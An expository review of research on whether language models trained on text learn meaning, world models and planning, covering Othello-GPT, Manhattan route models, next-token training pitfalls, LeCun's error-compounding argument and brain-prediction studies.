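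Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, though they don't claim that models have all of human meaning. People used the word "water" meaningfully before anyone knew what water is made of, and learning its composition enriched a concept they already had. On this view, adding a camera to a language model would likewise enrich concepts it already has.

Bender and Koller had answered an early form of this reply. They accept that networks represent which words are similar, but call similarity a weak reflection of meaning. They argue that relations between expressions are like syntax, and aren't meaning because a system might learn them from form. Bender still holds this position, saying in the 2025 interview that people always experience form and meaning together, while a model gets "form only".

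Bender and Koller's treatment of translation shows the trouble with this answer. Some systems learn to translate after training on two languages separately, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it could instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If that reply is allowed, no success with text could count against their thesis. The thesis becomes a definition of "meaning", which people may accept or reject, and it no longer limits what a system trained on text can do.

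Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a related position in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that conceptual roles can't take the place of intentions. Even if they are right, a system without intentions could still contain an accurate model of a game or a city.

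Others still require reference but set weaker conditions for it. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Models trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference. In a 2022 survey of the field, about half of the respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The overview also reports Ellie Pavlick's view that the way forward is to study the models' internal representations, which experimenters began doing with a board game.

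### A model that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves so far doesn't directly show who holds each square.

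In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. They trained it only on lists of moves, in which each move was one token labelling a square. The model received no rules, no board and no information about which squares were neighbours. The researchers trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random.

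The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. The version trained on championship games did so about 5 percent of the time. Memorization can't explain the 0.01 percent figure, because the number of possible games is vastly larger than the 20 million used in training. Li and colleagues also trained a new model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. When they tested it on games that began with the fourth, its error rate was 0.02 percent.

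To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its internal activations whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares, while probes with one additional layer were wrong on 1.7 percent.

The more complicated probe might itself be computing the board from traces of the moves. To check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it got 26 percent of squares wrong. Most of the board information must therefore have come from what the model had learned.

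### Editing the board

A probe can accurately read the board state from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information to choose its moves. To test whether it does, researchers can change the information and see whether the moves change.

Suppose a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black may play in the empty square because the move traps the two white discs. If the first disc were white, the move would be illegal unless it trapped discs in another direction. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network. They stopped it partway through its calculation, adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, and let the network finish. They did not change the list of moves in the input.

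They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 tests, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both measured against the edited board. The method worked just as well on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, where it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

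The edits are much better evidence than the probe alone, because they show that the model used its internal board to predict moves. Its predictions followed that board even when it contradicted the actual list of moves. The impossible boards also rule out that the edit just switched the model to a similar game from its training data, since no such game exists.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed. Those probes were trained to detect black and white, but the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The internal code for a black disc therefore reverses at every move, and a linear probe for "black" finds no consistent pattern. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes were right on more than 99 percent of squares in the later layers.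 This removed most of the remaining worry that the probes were working out the board themselves, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations and can do little that the network hasn't already done. The researchers could also edit the model's internal board by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations.

The stochastic parrot account of the mechanism is therefore wrong for this model. The octopus argument is harder to refute. The lists of moves don't indicate which token names the top left corner, or even that the squares lie on a wooden board, and Othello-GPT couldn't point to a disc in a photograph. It learned the structure of the game, which conceptual role theorists count as part of meaning and Bender and Koller don't.

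Othello is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules are few and exact, the random games covered every kind of position, and every disc can affect which moves are legal. Most subjects people write about have none of these advantages.

### A map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a messier domain, taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained models on journeys written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random walks. The models' top predictions were almost always legal turns. Probes could identify the current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the training data.

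These models had learned the map by the standards of the early Othello work, but Vafa and colleagues thought both tests were too easy. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven very tall columns. A program that ignores the board and always counts all seven columns as legal moves will almost never suggest an illegal one, because the columns take so long to fill.

They based stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about simple machines that identifies a state with the set of continuations possible from it. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are possible afterwards, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The model trained on shortest routes passed this test about 10 percent of the time, and the one trained on random walks about half the time. A second test measured whether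 a model could tell different intersections apart by the routes that lead on from them. The random-walk model did this almost perfectly and the shortest-route model did it poorly.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other roads. These errors mattered when a route was disrupted. Forcing the shortest-route model to take a random legal turn at 1 percent of steps reduced the share of its routes that reached the destination legally from nearly all to about two thirds.

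Their stricter tests also qualify the Othello result, because the model trained on random games did very well on them while the one trained on championship games did badly. In both domains, the better world model came from data generated without a goal, probably because expert players and efficient drivers cover only a small part of the possible games and routes. This is some evidence against the idea that high-quality human text is always the best training data.

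### Training a more coherent map

Part of the failure came from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same 91 million random walks, but trained for six passes through the data instead of one because performance had not levelled off after the first. It also compared ordinary next-token prediction with other training goals. In the table's last column, random legal detours replaced 75 percent of the model's own choices.

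| Training goal | Legal next turn | Valid routes | Same continuation from the same place | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 97.0% | 65% | 85.0% |
| Several future tokens, separately | 100% | 98.1% | 64% | 95.0% |
| Several future tokens, jointly | 100% | 97.1% | 32% | 87.0% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 98.7% | 71% | 95.0% |

The next-token model still gave different continuations for the same place in about a third of cases, although it handled detours far better than the early results would suggest. The model that predicted several tokens jointly found valid routes as often as the next-token model, but treated the same place consistently only half as often. Two models can therefore predict about equally well and differ greatly in how coherent their maps are.

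Teoh and colleagues trace this to the transformer architecture, which nearly all language models use. A driver who keeps a running note of her position can throw away the list of turns she has made. A transformer doesn't need such a note, because it can look up every earlier token for each prediction. It may recompute the position in a different way for each route, and next-token training rewards it as long as the prediction is right.

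The technical name for the running note is a belief state, a summary of the past that allows forecasts of the whole future as good as those based on the full history. Teoh and colleagues add a second training task, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the transformer's next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that a model that does both tasks perfectly must have a belief state. The current state gives the next token's probabilities, and the state plus that token gives the following state, so one can repeat these two steps to forecast as far ahead as one likes without consulting the past. Perfect next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the state at each position is a belief state.

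On ordinary text the benefit was small. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the extra task raised the average benchmark score from 58.8 to at most 59.2. The model with the best score was also slightly worse at predicting text from the collection it had trained on. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too small to show an advantage. Another possible reason is that common benchmarks seldom require anything like finding a way back after a detour.

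Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) give a more favourable answer to Vafa's challenge in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*. STRIPS is a long-established notation for planning problems. It describes a state as a set of true statements, and an action by its preconditions and the statements it makes true or false. For example, walking through a door requires "the door is open" to be true, and closing the door makes it false. The task is to learn these rules from sequences of actions, without seeing any states.

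To determine whether someone can walk through the door, a model has to find the most recent action that affected the door. Núñez-Molina and colleagues replaced the transformer's usual way of weighting earlier tokens with stick-breaking attention, which favours recent ones. Each earlier action gets a relevance score between 0 and 1, and its weight is this score multiplied by one minus the score of each later action. If the actions are "open the door, close the door, whistle", with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 0.08, 0.81 and 0.10. Closing the door gets the most weight, so the model can infer that the way is blocked.

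With this change, an otherwise fairly standard transformer learned the rules almost perfectly and generalized well. Ordinary planning programs could use what it had learned to solve problems whose starting points and goals were not in the training data. Transformers with the usual attention failed on long lists of actions. But when Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted explicit rules from a transformer trained on short lists, those rules worked on long ones.

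So learning to judge the next action can produce a world model good enough for planning, at least in small worlds with exact rules. The comparison with language modelling is weaker because the training data included labelled examples of impossible actions, and ordinary text rarely states what couldn't have come next.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether a model that predicts orbits would also get from describing them to explaining them.

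They trained a transformer with about 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, and its maximum is 1. Then they trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should need only a few examples for this, since the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance.

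The transformer predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by the transformer's predictions, and got a different and physically meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. One involved the sine of the reciprocal of a sine. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

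They also gave three commercial models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) some of the forces in a system and asked for the rest. The models' answers also implied incorrect laws, although all three can state Newton's law when asked.

The contrast between orbits and forces is less surprising given how easily a planet's next position can be predicted. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and its position is recorded 100 times per orbit. A program with no information about gravity could predict each position by repeating the planet's last step in a straight line. Its error would be about 0.4 percent of the orbit's radius, which gives an R² of 0.99998. This method quickly becomes less accurate with fewer observations per orbit, so it doesn't fully explain the transformer's score. But it shows that a near-perfect score may depend very little on knowing the force.

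The force test is also somewhat harsh, because it depends on the planet's mass, and the orbits contain little information about that. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. This excuses errors about mass, but not a law whose dependence on distance changes from one sample to the next.

Teoh and colleagues introduce their work with a human precedent, Ptolemy's astronomy. His Earth-centred system predicted the positions of the planets well, but it implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at others. Anyone who looked at the Moon could have seen that this was false, because its apparent size never doubles. But people had little reason to correct the error, because the predictions they cared about were good.

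Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. After a little further training on new tasks, models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the editing experiments, which showed that the model uses an internal board to find legal moves. The result suggests that on a new task, the model relies on the features that mattered most for the old one.

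### What a good predictor has to contain

Suppose a predictor gave the correct probabilities after every possible history. If two histories led to different futures, its forecasts would have to differ, and so would its internal activity. The network would therefore have to contain the information that distinguishes one state of the world from another, to the extent that it affects later tokens. This logical argument is enough to refute the claim that form carries no information about what lies behind it.

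The same reasoning doesn't apply to facts that never affect the sequence, such as what the Othello discs are made of. It also doesn't show how the network stores the information. The network could have a single code for an intersection or a hundred codes, one for each route to it, and still predict perfectly. A new task would be easy to learn with the single code but might be very hard with the hundred.

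Real models also fall short of this ideal, and their average score may not show it. The random walks in the taxi data are about 50 tokens long. If errors are independent, a model that completes 97 percent of such routes makes a mistake at roughly 0.06 percent of turns. That error rate rounds to zero in a test of single turns and has little effect on the training loss. The mistakes can cluster in situations that are rare in training, much as a model could fail to solve the murder in a detective novel with almost no increase in its loss.

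This is more encouraging for large language models than the taxi study alone, because the better results in Manhattan and Othello came from varied data, and language models train on text far more varied than a collection of shortest routes. But Vafa and colleagues could measure incoherence only because they had the true street map and could generate as many test routes as they liked. Nobody has a comparable map of everything that text describes, so researchers can check a language model's world model only in domains where they know the right answers and can construct unusual cases.

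## A path-finding puzzle that next-token training fails

Even with a perfect map of Manhattan, a model still has to complete a route without a wrong turn. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that models that write one token at a time can't do this reliably because small errors accumulate. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan raised a different objection in 2024, showing that next-token training can stop a model from learning the most important step at all.

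### Errors that compound

LeCun's argument assumes that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, that errors are independent, and that nothing can repair them. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, is correct about once in 23,000 times. Better training that cuts e to 0.001 brings the 1,000-token answer back to 37 percent, but an answer of 10,000 tokens is then about as unlikely to be correct as the 1,000-token one was before.

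In 2026, models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a correct answer, and coding agents work on a piece of software for hours. According to the formula, a system that completes a 100,000-token task half the time can make a fatal error on only about one token in 144,000. Models visibly make mistakes much more often than that, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong for them.

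The weakest assumption is that nothing can repair an error. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56", most examiners would accept the answer even though it contains a wrong token. One could reply that 54 is not an error in LeCun's sense, since a correct answer could still follow it. The formula then still holds, but e may be tiny for a model that corrects itself, and we can't estimate it from how often the model writes a wrong token.

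Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes recovery as a chain with two states, on track and off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance per token of going off track and, once off, a 10 percent chance per token of returning. As the text gets longer, the chance that the model is on track levels off at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91 percent. Miranda proposes testing whether this curve or LeCun's fits real systems better, but gives no results.

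An outside checker, such as the proof-verifying program Lean, helps even more. Suppose a proof has ten steps of 100 tokens each, and the model gets each step right 37 percent of the time. If the checker tests every step and the model retries each one until it passes, the proof takes about 27 step attempts, or 2,700 tokens. If the checker tests only finished proofs, the model needs about 23,000 full attempts, or 23 million tokens. Most kinds of writing have no such checker, so this answer to LeCun works better for mathematics and programming than for history essays.

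LeCun stated the other assumption openly. His slide, as reproduced by the news site PPC Land, includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption greatly affects the chance of an error-free answer. If errors came in bursts of ten, with the average rate still at 1 percent, a 1,000-token answer would contain one burst on average and have about a 37 percent chance of containing none.

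Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only a few tokens put an answer at risk. They cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and they expect errors on the rest to become rarer as context builds up. But concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't by itself make a flawless answer more likely. If all the errors in a 1,000-token answer fall on 90 key tokens and the average error rate is still 1 percent, each key token is wrong 11 percent of the time, and a flawless answer is slightly less likely than if the errors were spread evenly.

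Arbuzov and colleagues' argument depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text and may stop growing. An answer that depends on 20 decisions, each wrong 1 percent of the time, is right 82 percent of the time, whatever its length. The hypothesis seems plausible for a book that argues for one thesis, but less so for a large program. They acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities together on a single benchmark.

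They also point to majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. This raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. But voting works whenever the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones agree, and LeCun's formula allows for that. So his algebra is fine, but it describes the systems people use in 2026 poorly, mainly because those systems can notice a mistake and go back.

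### Predicting representations instead of tokens

LeCun's remedy, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts representations of data instead of the raw data. One network, the encoder, turns a stretch of video into a representation, which is a list of numbers. A second network uses that representation, and in some versions a planned action, to predict the representation of what comes next. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the encoder's output for what actually comes next.

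Given a clip of a ball rolling past a tree, a model that predicts pixels has to guess how each leaf will flutter, which nobody can do. The representation in a JEPA can keep the ball's speed and leave out the leaves. But if the encoder gave every clip the same representation, the forecasts would be perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse and have to design the training to prevent it.

The argument for JEPA is separate from the argument about compounding errors. In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun accepted that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, but objected that nobody can list everything that might happen next in the physical world. A JEPA that plans many steps ahead by building on its own forecasts will also accumulate errors, so any advantage has to come from forecasting the right things.

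Some evidence supports that advantage. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a probing study of video models which found that training the models to predict, rather than to reconstruct their input, made their internal states informative about actions. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound linking a JEPA's training error to the quality of its plans. In their experiments, predicting representations held up better than predicting raw input when observations were unpredictable or the planning task was hard.

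LeCun left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue the idea. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but still had no product in June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, one of its vice presidents described a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun grants that language models are becoming very good at writing code, as The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports, but he insists that they won't lead to human-level intelligence. The results for JEPA come from video and physical planning, so they don't show whether language models will reach a limit in mathematics or programming.

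### A star with five arms

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that errors can compound, but point out that LeCun's formula assumes a model that already predicts each token well. Such a model has learned the route and makes occasional errors, which a checker can correct. If the model never learned the route, a checker can't supply it.

They designed a puzzle in which training produces this second kind of failure. The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph with a central node and d arms, each a chain of nodes of the same length. Every node has a random number as its name. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, then the names of the centre and the goal, which is the node at the tip of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

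In a puzzle with five arms of four nodes each, the centre at 17 and the goal at 90, the answer might be 17, 42, 8, 63, 90. A person would probably start from the goal and work backwards. Only one connection leads to 90, and it comes from 63. The one into 63 comes from 8, and the one into 8 comes from 42, so the first step from the centre is to 42.

During training, teacher forcing gives away most of this answer, because the model always sees the true earlier tokens:

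1. To predict 42, the model sees only the puzzle and the starting point, 17. Five connections leave 17, and the right one depends on the goal.
2. To predict 8, it also sees 42. A single connection leads outward from 42, so the model can find it in the list and copy the other end.
3. It can predict 63 from 8, and 90 from 63, by the same lookup, without ever considering the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat. Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was relying on his trainer's involuntary cues to know when to stop.

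Once the model has learned the lookup, the last three nodes add almost nothing to the loss, while a blind guess among five arms at the first node adds log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The average over the four nodes is 0.58 bits. Training could still remove all of this loss, but not gradually, because the model has to chain three backward lookups to get from 90 to 42, and one wrong lookup spoils the result. If the network had ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one of the 1,000 combinations would lower the loss.

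Without the cheat, a model could learn to find the easier, later nodes first and work up to 42. Finding 63 from the goal takes one backward lookup, finding 8 takes two and finding 42 takes three. But once the model can copy 63 from the previous step, training doesn't teach it to find 63 from the goal.

To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer with no earlier training, the large version of GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. With five arms, all three fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the path 19.1, 19.4 and 20.2 percent of the time. Choosing an arm at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. With two arms the models scored about 49 percent, and with ten arms between 8 and 10 percent, compared with 50 and 10 percent for random choice.

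The researchers also tested for the cheat directly by writing the first node of a randomly chosen arm into the answer and letting the models continue. On graphs with five arms, the models followed that arm to its tip at least 99.5 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This is nearly the opposite of what LeCun describes, because the model makes its one mistake at the first step and then continues without error.

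A perfect next-token predictor would solve the puzzle. The fault is in what training finds, and the low average loss hides it.

### Training changes that fix it

The table gives the percentage of new graphs solved, where each graph has five arms of four nodes. A dash marks a combination that Bachmann and Nagarajan don't report.

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
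| Ordinary | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| First node only | – | 18.9 | – |
| Path written backwards | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| True path hidden | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

Writing the path backwards makes every step a simple lookup, because only one connection leads inward from each node. All three models learn to do this, so they can do each step of the solution, but ordinary training doesn't teach them to put the steps together before they write.

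In the last row, the researchers used what they call teacherless training, replacing the true earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder so that the model had to predict the entire path from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 Large solved nearly all the graphs this way and learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. However, its accuracy dropped to zero on graphs with much longer arms, and the other two models couldn't fit the training data. A later study, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also found that the method worked inconsistently, but took the successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

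The second row shows that GPT-2 Large did no better when the first node was the only thing it had to learn. The problem is therefore that it lacks the intermediate lessons, not that the cheat pushes it into a bad state in which it can't learn that node.

The next-latent prediction that Teoh and colleagues tried on taxi routes addresses the same weakness. The auxiliary network that predicts the transformer's next internal state has no access to the list of connections, so the state at the centre of the star would have to contain some information about what follows 42. Copying from the list would no longer be enough. Teoh and colleagues report that the method improved on ordinary training in planning that requires looking ahead. The auxiliary network can also draft several tokens for the transformer to check, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

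This training goal resembles JEPA because the model learns to predict a representation. But training also keeps the ordinary next-token loss, and the trained model still writes one token at a time. LeCun's idea about what to predict may therefore be useful even if he is wrong that researchers must abandon language models.

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that it is uncertain how far the puzzle's results apply to ordinary text. They didn't test very large models. They found a milder version of the effect in three-digit addition, which a small model learned faster when the answer was reversed or hidden. They offer only a conjecture about fiction. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. A model that has already read about the betrayal and a confession can easily predict the resolution, so it may never learn that the author had to think of the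 double agent before writing the betrayal. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them.

The analogy with the star is imperfect, because guessing early that Bob is a double agent helps a reader predict his later behaviour, such as an attack that he deliberately bungles. In the star, knowing the goal doesn't help predict 8, 63 or 90 once the previous node is visible. Working out the plan in a novel can therefore reduce the loss at many points, so training has more chances to reward it.

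### Why the first step matters for originality

A puzzle with one right answer is a poor test of whether a model can produce something new. *Roll the Dice and Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) tests this with small tasks that have many acceptable answers.

In one of them, a hidden network links parents to their children. Each training example names two children and then the parent they share, and the model has to generate new examples that fit the network. The natural method is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children, but the text puts the parent last. A model trained on the next token can learn to infer the parent from the children, just as it infers 8 from 42. After that, it gets little training signal to choose the parent first.

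Tasks like this one are small-scale versions of what Boden called combinational creativity. Other tasks correspond to her exploratory creativity and require a new pattern that obeys given rules, such as a set of connections that form a circle. The researchers counted outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Next-token training did worse on this measure than teacherless training and diffusion models, and it led to more copying of training examples.

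The researchers argue that an original answer often begins with a choice that appears nowhere in the preceding text and sometimes becomes visible only at the end of the answer. Next-token training rewards the model for filling in what follows from the words already there. The researchers also tried putting a random string at the start of the model's input instead of raising the temperature. This worked about as well and sometimes better, perhaps because the model can settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping several open at every token.

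These results partly support the view that next-token training limits originality, but they contradict the stronger claim that it can't produce anything new. Models trained this way still produced valid examples they had never seen, though fewer of them. The tasks don't involve changing the rules, which is the kind of creativity for which the stronger claim is most plausible.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

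In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a language model choosing the last word of a line in advance. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found activity patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" inside the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

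They then edited these patterns, as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". These results are much better evidence of planning than the GPT-J probes, because the intended last word shaped the words leading up to it.

Teacher forcing evidently didn't prevent the model from learning this, probably because knowing the rhyme helps it predict the rest of the line. If the line will end in "rabbit", words about hunger become more probable several tokens earlier, so choosing the ending early reduces the loss on each of those tokens. In the star graph, planning ahead doesn't reduce the loss across several tokens in this way.

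Not every model plans this way. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues proposed causal tests to distinguish planning from improvising. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvised on the rhyming task where Claude had planned. On similar short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't. Instruction tuning refined planning that the base model already did. So at least in this model, the ability to plan came from pretraining, despite the shortcuts that next-token prediction allows.

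### How many steps ahead

Choosing a rhyme and writing towards it takes much less lookahead than tracing a long path. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used the star puzzle again in *The Depth Ceiling* to measure how many steps ahead models can plan, counting each node on an arm as one step. They asked only for the first node and allowed no written reasoning, so the model had to trace the arm internally. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it couldn't work up from easier cases.

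A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps. This is compatible with the "complete failure" of 2024, because the shortest arms for which Bachmann and Nagarajan report scores had four nodes, though Xu and colleagues present it as a correction. Making the small transformer deeper or wider didn't enable it to plan four steps. Much larger models, including GPT-4o, could plan four or five steps after fine-tuning.

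GPT-5.4 reached a depth of seven with its reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in its input. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune the model, so its true limit may be higher. But the measure is generous, because a model passes at a given depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one of the five numbers of arms tested.

Large models trained on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance, but some trained on five-step puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. The successful models had the capacity for the longer calculation, which only repeats the same lookup, but models couldn't learn it when every training puzzle was that long. Xu and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep puzzles.

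This fits the explanation of the original failure, since short puzzles teach the model what the cheat keeps it from learning. It is also mildly encouraging for training on human text, which contains easy problems as well as hard ones. But GPT-5.4 had trained on a vast amount of such text and got only seven steps into a very simple puzzle.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards before answering, the models solved puzzles of 20 steps, the longest tried, after only 20 updates to their weights. Each written step became input for the next, so the model never had to work out the whole chain internally. Xu and colleagues add that if the limit applies to other kinds of problem, people who supervise AI systems have reason to read this written reasoning, because a complicated plan would probably have to appear there.

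## The brain listening to a story: do people predict the next word too?

Lindsey and colleagues found traces of the word "rabbit" inside a language model before it began writing the line that ended with it. Neuroscientists have looked in people's brains for similar traces of a word before the listener hears it. If people constantly predict the next word, it is harder to dismiss a system for having learned by doing the same. The results are striking, but there are serious doubts about what they mean.

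### Electrodes and a podcast

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports brain recordings from nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute episode of the radio programme This American Life. The researchers did not ask them to predict anything. They used electrocorticography (ECoG), with a total of 1,339 electrodes placed directly on the patients' brains. ECoG follows activity in a small patch of brain from moment to moment, whereas functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and blurs together activity over a second or two.

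To look for upcoming words, the researchers described each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers. Words with similar uses have similar lists. The main analysis used a standard set of embeddings that gives a word the same 50 numbers wherever it appears. It worked like this:

1. Choose an electrode and a time relative to the start of each word, such as half a second before it.
2. Use linear regression to find 50 weights that bring the weighted sum of a word's numbers as close as possible to the activity at that time.
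3. Apply the weights to words left out of the previous step, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.
4. Move the time by 25 milliseconds and repeat.

If the predictions are better than chance at a time before the word starts, the activity at that time contains information about a word the patient hasn't heard yet.

Goldstein and colleagues averaged the results over 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words. The correlation peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began. At the podcast's average speed, 800 milliseconds is a little more than two words.

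Embeddings from GPT-2, which also depend on the preceding words, fitted the activity better, and the fit was above chance up to four seconds before the word was heard. The early fit probably arises because GPT-2's embedding of a word contains information about the words before it, which the brain was processing at the time. Listeners are unlikely to foresee a particular word four seconds ahead, since that is about eleven words.

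The most persuasive test used GPT-2's mistakes. When its top guess was wrong, brain activity before the word contained information about the guess, while activity afterwards reflected the word the patients heard. The researchers got similar results using guesses from 50 other people, who predicted the transcript one word at a time. Their guesses often matched GPT-2's. For example, "monkeys" was the guess from both after a passage about throwing down cookies "to try to entice the".

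Brain activity before a word was also higher when GPT-2 was more confident in its prediction. About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was higher when the word was unexpected. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models like GPT-2 share three principles: they predict the next word, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent each word according to its context. The researchers did not claim that the internal mechanisms are the same.

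### Better predictors fit the brain better

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, two from fMRI and one from ECoG. They fed each model the sentences that people had read or heard, then used regression to predict the people's brain activity from the model's internal activity. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. The best model, the largest version of GPT-2, explained close to 100 percent of what any model could explain in two of the three sets.

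The last figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is a percentage of a low ceiling. Brain recordings are noisy, so the researchers estimated the highest correlation any model could reach, and this ceiling was only 0.32 in the most reliable set. A model that reaches that ceiling accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in the recordings. In the set where people listened to stories, which is closest to the podcast experiment, the largest GPT-2 reached 32 percent of a ceiling of 0.20, a correlation of roughly 0.06.

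Models with random weights also predicted brain activity well above chance, although they had learned nothing from prediction. Schrimpf and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's architecture matters. The result also shows how much a regression can extract from any rich set of numbers. A good fit means that the relevant information is somewhere in the model's activity, but *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) notes that it doesn't show which components carry that information.

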